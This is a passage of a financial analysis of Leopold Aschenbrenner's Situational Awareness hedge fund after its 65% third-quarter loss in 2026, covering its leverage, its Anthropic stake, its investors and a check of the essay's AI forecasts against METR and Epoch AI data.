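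If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $275m on them. Its calls probably did badly too. At an expected volatility of 90%, the six-month call in the example above is worth about $25 under standard option pricing. If the stock fell 35% in the first month, as Nebius did, the call would be worth about $6, a loss of about three-quarters.

But it isn't known whether the fund still owned these positions when prices fell, because the filing covers only one day. Some evidence suggests it had already sold some of its calls. The 13F total was $1.58bn, with options counted at the value of the shares they cover. The five shareholdings made up about $530m of that, leaving $1.05bn for everything else. McElligott's mystery buyer had calls covering more than $1.1bn of stock, since a call's price moves by less than that of the shares it covers. If that buyer was the fund, it had probably sold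 some of those calls by the end of September, unless the stocks had fallen or the filing didn't have to include some of the custom contracts.

The losses were manageable even in a bad case. If the calls had cost $315m and all expired worthless, and the fund had also lost $275m on SharonAI, the total loss would have been $590m, or about 6% of a $10bn fund.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November and raised $81.3bn, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day but had traded as low as $73.85 by 25 November.

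The fund's Anthropic stake was probably worth about $7bn at the offer price. This assumes that the usual estimate of $5bn was based on Anthropic's May valuation of $965bn, and that the company listed at about the $1.4tn that Hedgeweek reports it was aiming for. On the same assumptions, the stake was worth about $8bn at the first day's close and $6bn at the low a few days later. If the fund had completed the July sale of $3.5bn of these shares at a 20% discount, it would have missed about $2bn of gains by the listing.

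A 24% fall in a week would have wiped out almost all the equity of a fund that had bought the shares with 4x leverage. Situational Awareness had no debt, so it could wait. It was still taking a big risk on one company, because the stake was probably more than half of its assets.

After Anthropic's listing, about 70% of the fund was in listed stocks and 30% in private companies, the reverse of the August split. The fund didn't have to buy any stocks for this to happen. If, for example, it had $3bn of listed stocks and $7bn of private investments in August, including $5bn of Anthropic, the listing alone would have raised the listed share from 30% to 80%.

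Aschenbrenner told investors that he might reduce the Anthropic position as he would any other. He was in no hurry to do so, and wrote that it would be his largest holding "by some margin" even if he were building the portfolio from scratch. He may also not have been allowed to sell yet, because existing shareholders often have to wait several months after a company goes public.

Once any such restriction ends, the fund can sell Anthropic shares on an exchange. In July it had to look for approved buyers. The fund could also borrow against the stake, because banks are much more willing to lend against listed shares than private ones. But if Aschenbrenner used the loans to buy chip and data-centre stocks, a loss of confidence in AI would reduce the value of both those stocks and the collateral.

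### The letter of 24 November

In the November letter, Aschenbrenner reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter and gained 88.5% in the year to September, both after fees. The fund lost 67% in July alone, which implies that it gained about 6% in August and September combined. Because both losses are rounded, the true gain could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

Dina reports that Aschenbrenner wrote, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." The fund had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Without either, it can still lose a lot of money, but it can't owe more than it owns, and a lender can't force it to sell. Aschenbrenner can still bet against a company by buying puts.

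Aschenbrenner was looking for an experienced chief risk officer. At many hedge funds, this person checks how much the portfolio could lose and can order traders to cut their positions. At Situational Awareness, the risk officer would need the power to overrule Aschenbrenner, who runs the investments and, as of March, owned most of the management company. A risk officer without that power would have made little difference in July.

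The letter lists 20 people who joined in 2026, including Kimberly Summe, the new chief compliance officer. The fund had about 30 employees by November, according to Hedgeweek, up from the eight in its June filing. A larger staff should make it easier to track positions and deal with several banks at once. Eight people had been doing that work for a portfolio of about $45bn.

Aschenbrenner wasn't accepting new money for the time being. BigGo Finance reports that he spent the autumn investing the fund's existing money and working on its internal problems. He also told investors that the opportunities now had "the highest potential return we have seen in the lifetime of the fund". He had made a similar case on 24 July, when he invited them to add money. Many AI stocks rose soon afterwards, but by then the fund had sold most of its AI stocks to Citadel.

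### "Situational Awareness 2.0"

Five days before the letter's date, Hedgeweek summarised a Financial Times report that Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors. People involved called it "Situational Awareness 2.0". He was considering borrowing again and raising outside money in 2027, but had not decided on either.

One of the banks was Jefferies, which had refused to be the fund's prime broker because it was worried about how the fund hedged.

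The Financial Times report and the letter are consistent, since the letter describes what the fund is doing now and the talks were about next year. In the letter, Aschenbrenner also told investors that he expected to short stocks again one day and might borrow again, but less than before. According to Yang, he had told several prime brokers much the same by September.

The talks are harder to reconcile with his statement in July that the fund would do without bank loans. Investors could reasonably have taken that as a lasting change, but less than four months later he was talking to banks about borrowing again.

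Whether he can borrow and still keep his promise about existential risk depends on how much he borrows. If prices fall by x and the banks require equity of at least a share m of the portfolio, the most leverage a fund can start with and still avoid a margin call is

L = 1 / (1 − (1 − x)(1 − m))

The table uses two values of m, because banks may ask for more collateral when markets are turbulent.

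| Fall in the portfolio | Highest safe leverage if banks require 15% | If they require 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (average of six main holdings in July) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If the fund is "totally wrong" about AI, AI stocks could easily fall 80%, as many internet stocks did after 2000. To survive that without a margin call, the fund could borrow only about 10 to 20 cents for each dollar of its own money, too little to raise its returns much. If Aschenbrenner returns to leverage of even 2, he will be betting that AI stocks won't fall again as they did in July 2026.

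### What investors could do

Few of the fund's investors have spoken publicly. One who did, John Pfeffer, sympathised with Aschenbrenner. It is unclear how many investors accepted the invitation to add money on 1 August. In September, 杨 reported that it wasn't known whether the fund had raised any money for its new stock purchases.

Most investors were locked in and couldn't have withdrawn their money in August. Their exact withdrawal dates aren't public and may vary by investor. The first investors invested on 1 November 2024, so a two-year commitment would have ended in November 2026 and a three-year one would end in November 2027.

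These restrictions protected the fund when it was weakest. If it had $3bn of listed stocks and $7bn of private investments in August, and investors with 40% of the fund had asked for their money back, it would have had to sell every listed stock and still find another $1bn. The remaining investors would have held only private investments. Once the fund is free to sell its Anthropic shares, the company's listing will make withdrawals much easier to pay.

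Investors have different reasons to stay depending on when they joined. Someone who invested $100 at the start of 2026 had about $189 at the end of September and could leave with a profit if the rules allowed it. Someone who invested $100 on 1 July had about $35 and needs the fund to gain 186% to recover the original investment.

Fees may give late investors another reason to stay, and Aschenbrenner a reason to look for new ones. Hedge funds usually have a high-water mark, which means the manager takes a share of an investor's profits only after making up that investor's earlier losses. If Situational Awareness has one, a person whose $100 investment on 1 July fell to $35 won't pay a profit share until it is back to $100. If they moved the $35 to another fund, they would pay a share from the first dollar of profit. Aschenbrenner would also collect a share from the first dollar of profit on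 any new money he raised in 2027.

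## What the losses say about the forecast behind the fund

Investors in Situational Awareness were betting on four claims: that AI would advance as fast as the essay predicted, that this would raise the profits of companies supplying chips, memory, power and data centres, that those companies' share prices didn't yet reflect the higher profits, and that the fund's bets were the right size. Each claim can be true while the next is false, though commentary on the collapse tends to treat them as one.

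AI could advance quickly without enriching its suppliers if they build too much capacity. Suppose a memory maker sells a chip for $150 during a shortage and spends $80 making it. If the price drops to $85 when its rivals' new factories open, the company has to sell 14 times as many chips to earn the same profit.

Suppliers can also prosper while their shareholders lose money. Cisco made much of the equipment that carries internet traffic, and its yearly revenue roughly tripled between 2000 and 2025. But investors who bought its shares at the peak in March 2000 waited until December 2025 for the price to recover, because they had paid for even faster growth.

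A fund can go broke even if the shares it buys are undervalued. If a share worth $200 trades at $100 and falls to $57 before rising to $200, an investor who buys at $100 without borrowing doubles their money. A fund that buys at the same price with leverage of 4 loses everything by the time the share falls to $75.

A wrong forecast can also make money if enough other investors come to believe it and bid up the shares. So the fund's results are a poor test of how fast AI is advancing, and checking the essay's predictions directly is a better one.

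### How the essay's forecasts have fared

*Situational Awareness* is unusually concrete, as Antoine Buteau observes. Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, extends two trends. The computing used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were getting about three times as much out of the same hardware each year. Together, these trends increase "effective compute" tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. The chapter's headline forecast is 100,000-fold growth by the end of 2027, which also requires a training cluster at the top of Aschenbrenner's range, costing $100bn or more. He expected this growth to produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely string sentences together, to GPT-4.

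The power and revenue forecasts in the table come from a later chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner (2024).

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do an AI researcher's work | 2027 | On course, but weak on judgement |
| A training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars | End of 2027 | Met early |
| A 1 GW cluster | 2026 | Roughly met |
| A 10 GW cluster | 2028 | Well behind |
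| A 100 GW cluster | 2030 | Very unlikely |
| One company earning AI revenue at a rate of $100bn a year | Mid-2026 | Anthropic reached $81bn in October |
| A government takeover of the leading labs | 2027–28 | Little sign of it |

The best public measurements of capability come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, time horizons would reach about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, by the end of 2027.

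However, the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth trying. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

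The essay also predicted that AI would start speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this has begun. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

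The essay's forecasts for computing power were accurate up to 2026 but look too fast after that. It forecasts that the largest cluster will grow tenfold every two years. Epoch AI, which tracks data centres, estimates that the largest one had a capacity of 946 MW in June 2026 and that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about fivefold every two years. At that rate the largest site would reach 10 GW in 2029. Builders' plans imply even slower growth, since the largest site that Epoch AI lists for May 2028 is a Microsoft one of 2.3 GW. The forecast of about 10 GW in 2028 could still come true, because a lab can train one model across several sites.

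A 100 GW cluster by 2030 would need most of the electricity that forecasters expect all American data centres to need. MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?* quotes an S&P forecast of 134 GW for 2030, up from 76 GW in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects the country to add less than 10 GW of gas power a year in 2026 and 2027. CFA UK quotes a BloombergNEF estimate that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in a year.

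Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that electricity would be the bottleneck. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which scores the essay's predictions up to May 2026, notes that lead times for large gas turbines have reached six years and that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for a single site. If power stays scarce, companies such as Bloom Energy can charge more for it, but the labs will get their computing later than the essay assumed, which counts against Aschenbrenner's timetable.

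Dubach finds that the technical and energy forecasts mostly came true and the political ones mostly didn't. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over AI development and tighten export controls, but the labs stayed private and competitive, and the government loosened the controls. Extending a trend works better for chips than for government decisions, and share prices also depend on people's decisions.

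### Whether only the borrowing went wrong

Many commentators think the forecast was sound but the fund borrowed too much. *The Big Lesson from the Implosion* (Kim, 2026) places the fund in a long line of hedge funds that started with a good idea and collapsed because of hubris and leverage. According to *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026), the valuation professor Aswath Damodaran blames conviction for making the bets too large. The Free Press writes that Aschenbrenner "turned out to be right" about the pace of AI. 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026) says he got the direction entirely right but failed just before things improved.

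Prices before and during July support this view. SanDisk had risen almost tenfold in the first half of the year, so even after losing 55% it was worth more than four times its price at the end of 2025. The main chip index doubled and then lost 21% in July, which left it up nearly 60% for the year. Someone who bought these stocks in January without borrowing would still have been far ahead on the worst day of the crash. Nothing that happened in July slowed AI down or cancelled SanDisk's contracts.

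But Aschenbrenner didn't buy everything in January. He greatly increased his SanDisk and Micron holdings in the second quarter, after much of the rise. Some of the same stocks again fell by more than a third in October. His lenders didn't cause that fall, because the fund had no debt by then and Citadel had long since shed most of the risk it took over. Investors who had bought AI stocks near the top could lose a lot without borrowing anything.

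Blaming the losses on timing also doesn't excuse the forecast, because the essay's most distinctive claim was about dates. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), reports that Elon Musk thinks Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence but that timing matters enormously when investing on a steep and volatile curve. The evidence fits the narrower conclusion that the fund borrowed too much for stocks this volatile, and that the stocks were cheap in early 2025 but much less clearly cheap in June 2026.

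### Whether leveraged buying made the gains

A more damaging possibility is that borrowed money pushed up the prices that made Aschenbrenner look right. A fund that keeps its leverage constant has to borrow and buy more as prices rise, which helps push prices up further. The leveraged funds popular in South Korea did this every day.

The Free Press reported that investors studied the fund's filings so they could buy the same stocks. If this added demand raised prices, it improved the fund's returns, which attracted more money and more imitators. When the process reversed in July, fast-rising volatile stocks had their worst fall since the COVID-19 crash of 2020, according to Zacks. On this view, the 439% gain reflected how much money investors had put into the same idea and was never good evidence of insight.

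If borrowed money had caused the whole rise, though, prices should have fallen most of the way back once the borrowers sold. SanDisk rose from about $240 at the end of 2025 to $2,274 in June. In mid-August, after a month of forced selling, it still traded at $1,542, keeping nearly two-thirds of the gain. The fund had owned less than 2% of the company. The memory makers were also earning large profits.

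The argument is stronger for small companies such as Core Scientific, where the fund had owned more than 9% of the shares. It also holds for the size of the fund's returns. An investor could have doubled their money in the first half of 2026 by owning the whole chip index, without judging which suppliers would do best. The 439% return came partly from choosing memory early and partly from borrowing, which ordinarily raises returns in a boom.

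### Whether investors were right to doubt AI spending

The July sellers may have had a good reason to sell. The large technology companies' capital spending could top $1tn in 2027, according to a CNBC report cited by the Carnegie Endowment. If the assets they buy last six years on average, $1tn worth would lose about $167bn in value a year. A 10% return would require another $100bn a year, so a single year's investment would have to earn about $267bn a year after paying for electricity and staff. In the first quarter of 2026, AI sales outside China were only about $25bn, against an estimated $21bn of depreciation on data centres and chips.

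Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks. 虎嗅网 mentions a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, about circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. Nvidia, for example, invested $2bn in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. Even a supplier with record profits is a bad investment if its customers later find they overspent and stop buying.

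AI revenue has since grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1bn in early 2025 to $81bn in October 2026, according to ifeng. The big technology companies kept to their spending plans after the crash. Those plans guarantee orders for suppliers but don't show that the spending will be profitable, since companies can be just as committed to a bad investment.

The doubts were reasonable, but July's falls were probably too large to come from doubt alone. Suppose a stock is worth $300 if the boom lasts and $20 if it doesn't. An investor who puts the chance of a lasting boom at 75% would pay $230. To justify a 43% fall in the price, that chance has to drop to about 40%. Higher interest rates and cheap Chinese models were bad news, but probably not bad enough to change a careful investor's estimate that much in one month. Forced selling probably explains part of the difference,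 and the rebound is consistent with that.

Doubts remain, though. AI stocks fell again in October on worries about how companies would pay for new data centres, and Anthropic's shares traded as much as 11% below their offer price within a week of its November listing. But people who worried about a bubble have been early before. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England both warned of a sharp fall in AI stocks (Goldman, 2025, *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund*). Anyone who sold then missed the doubling of the chip index.

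### What two years of returns can prove

Goldman found that some people saw Aschenbrenner as a "rare genius" and others as a "lucky novice". The fund's returns can't settle this, because they swing too much. The uncertainty in a fund's average yearly return is roughly

volatility / √(number of years)

The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund is up 47% in H1, managing $1.5B* (2025). It gained roughly 200% over the whole year, which implies a gain of about 104% in the second half. It then gained 439% in the first half of 2026. These three half-year returns imply volatility of about 100% a year, though three is a very small sample. Over a year and a half, the uncertainty in the average annual return is 100% divided by √1.5, or about 80 percentage points.

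The fund's continuously compounded growth over that period averaged 186% a year, or 2.3 times the uncertainty in that average. Statisticians usually want a ratio of at least 2 before they rule out luck, so the fund's record narrowly met that standard on 30 June 2026.

The next quarter's 65% loss reversed that conclusion. It cut the average to 99% a year and raised the estimated volatility to about 180%, which makes the uncertainty about 136 points. The ratio is now 0.7, and a fund with no edge could easily have produced the same record. One quarter could change the conclusion because there was so little evidence before it.

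The fund would need about (2 × volatility / edge)² years to reach a ratio of 2, where the edge is its true average growth above what it would get by luck.

| True edge per year | Years needed at 60% volatility | At 100% | At 180% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23 | 64 | 207 |
| 50% | 6 | 16 | 52 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 4 | 13 |

At the fund's volatility before July, even a manager with an edge of 50% a year would need 16 years to prove it.

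The test is also too easy on the fund. Out of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 would pass it by chance, and those are the ones journalists write about. The fund's stocks largely rose and fell together, so its record is closer to one big bet than to dozens of separate ones. Percentage returns also don't show how much money was at stake. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) puts the fund's starting size at just over $100m, while The Next Web puts it at about $225m. Reports put its size just before it lost 67% at between $30bn and $45bn.

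One terrible month can't prove that Aschenbrenner lacked insight, since even 18 spectacular months couldn't prove that he had it. His dated forecasts are better evidence, because each can turn out right or wrong regardless of share prices.

### The forecasts in the November letter

The investor letter of November 2026 contains a bolder set of forecasts, none of which has come due. ifeng reports this timetable:

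- June 2027: Anthropic's AI, Claude, does half of the company's research and development.
- November 2027: Claude does 95% of it.
- End of 2027: AI researchers surpass human ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic together earn revenue at a rate of more than $1tn a year.
- 2028: Full superintelligence arrives.

Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring roughly three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six years. He acknowledges that he assumed the curve behind the Claude dates rather than fitting it to data.

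His evidence comes mostly from inside the labs. For every hour an Anthropic researcher works, AI agents work 19, and the company's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. 虎嗅网 objects that the companies report these figures themselves and that Aschenbrenner extends them in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If code output rose 45-fold while progress only doubled, as METR estimates, writing code was not the main thing holding research back, and automating more of it may not help much.

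The revenue forecast requires roughly sevenfold growth in about a year, which is slower than Anthropic's recent growth of about twelvefold a year but from a far larger base. Aschenbrenner suggests in his letter that 50,000 corporate customers could each spend $20m a year on Claude. Professional investors expect $120bn to $200bn from Anthropic alone, which would mean a very sharp slowdown. Either forecast could be badly wrong, and the fund will profit if revenue is well above what investors expect, even if it is far below $1tn.

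Aschenbrenner also predicts that Nvidia will lose its advantage over competitors. *巨亏65%后，25岁“AI股神”再放豪言* (小小, 2026) reports that he thinks Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and more than 400 other large American companies could lose most of their value. He expects gold and property to fall too, according to *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia could lose its lead if AI helps rivals design chips, which he expects from 2028. A fall in Nvidia's profit margins while its customers are still buying more chips would be a sign of this. If its sales fall because customers stop building data centres, the share price might drop as he predicted, but because of weaker demand rather than stronger competition.

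The forecast for June 2027 is the first to come due, and outsiders may struggle to check it because only Anthropic knows how much of its research Claude does. Aschenbrenner's largest holding is Anthropic, so he stands to gain if investors believe Claude does a large share.
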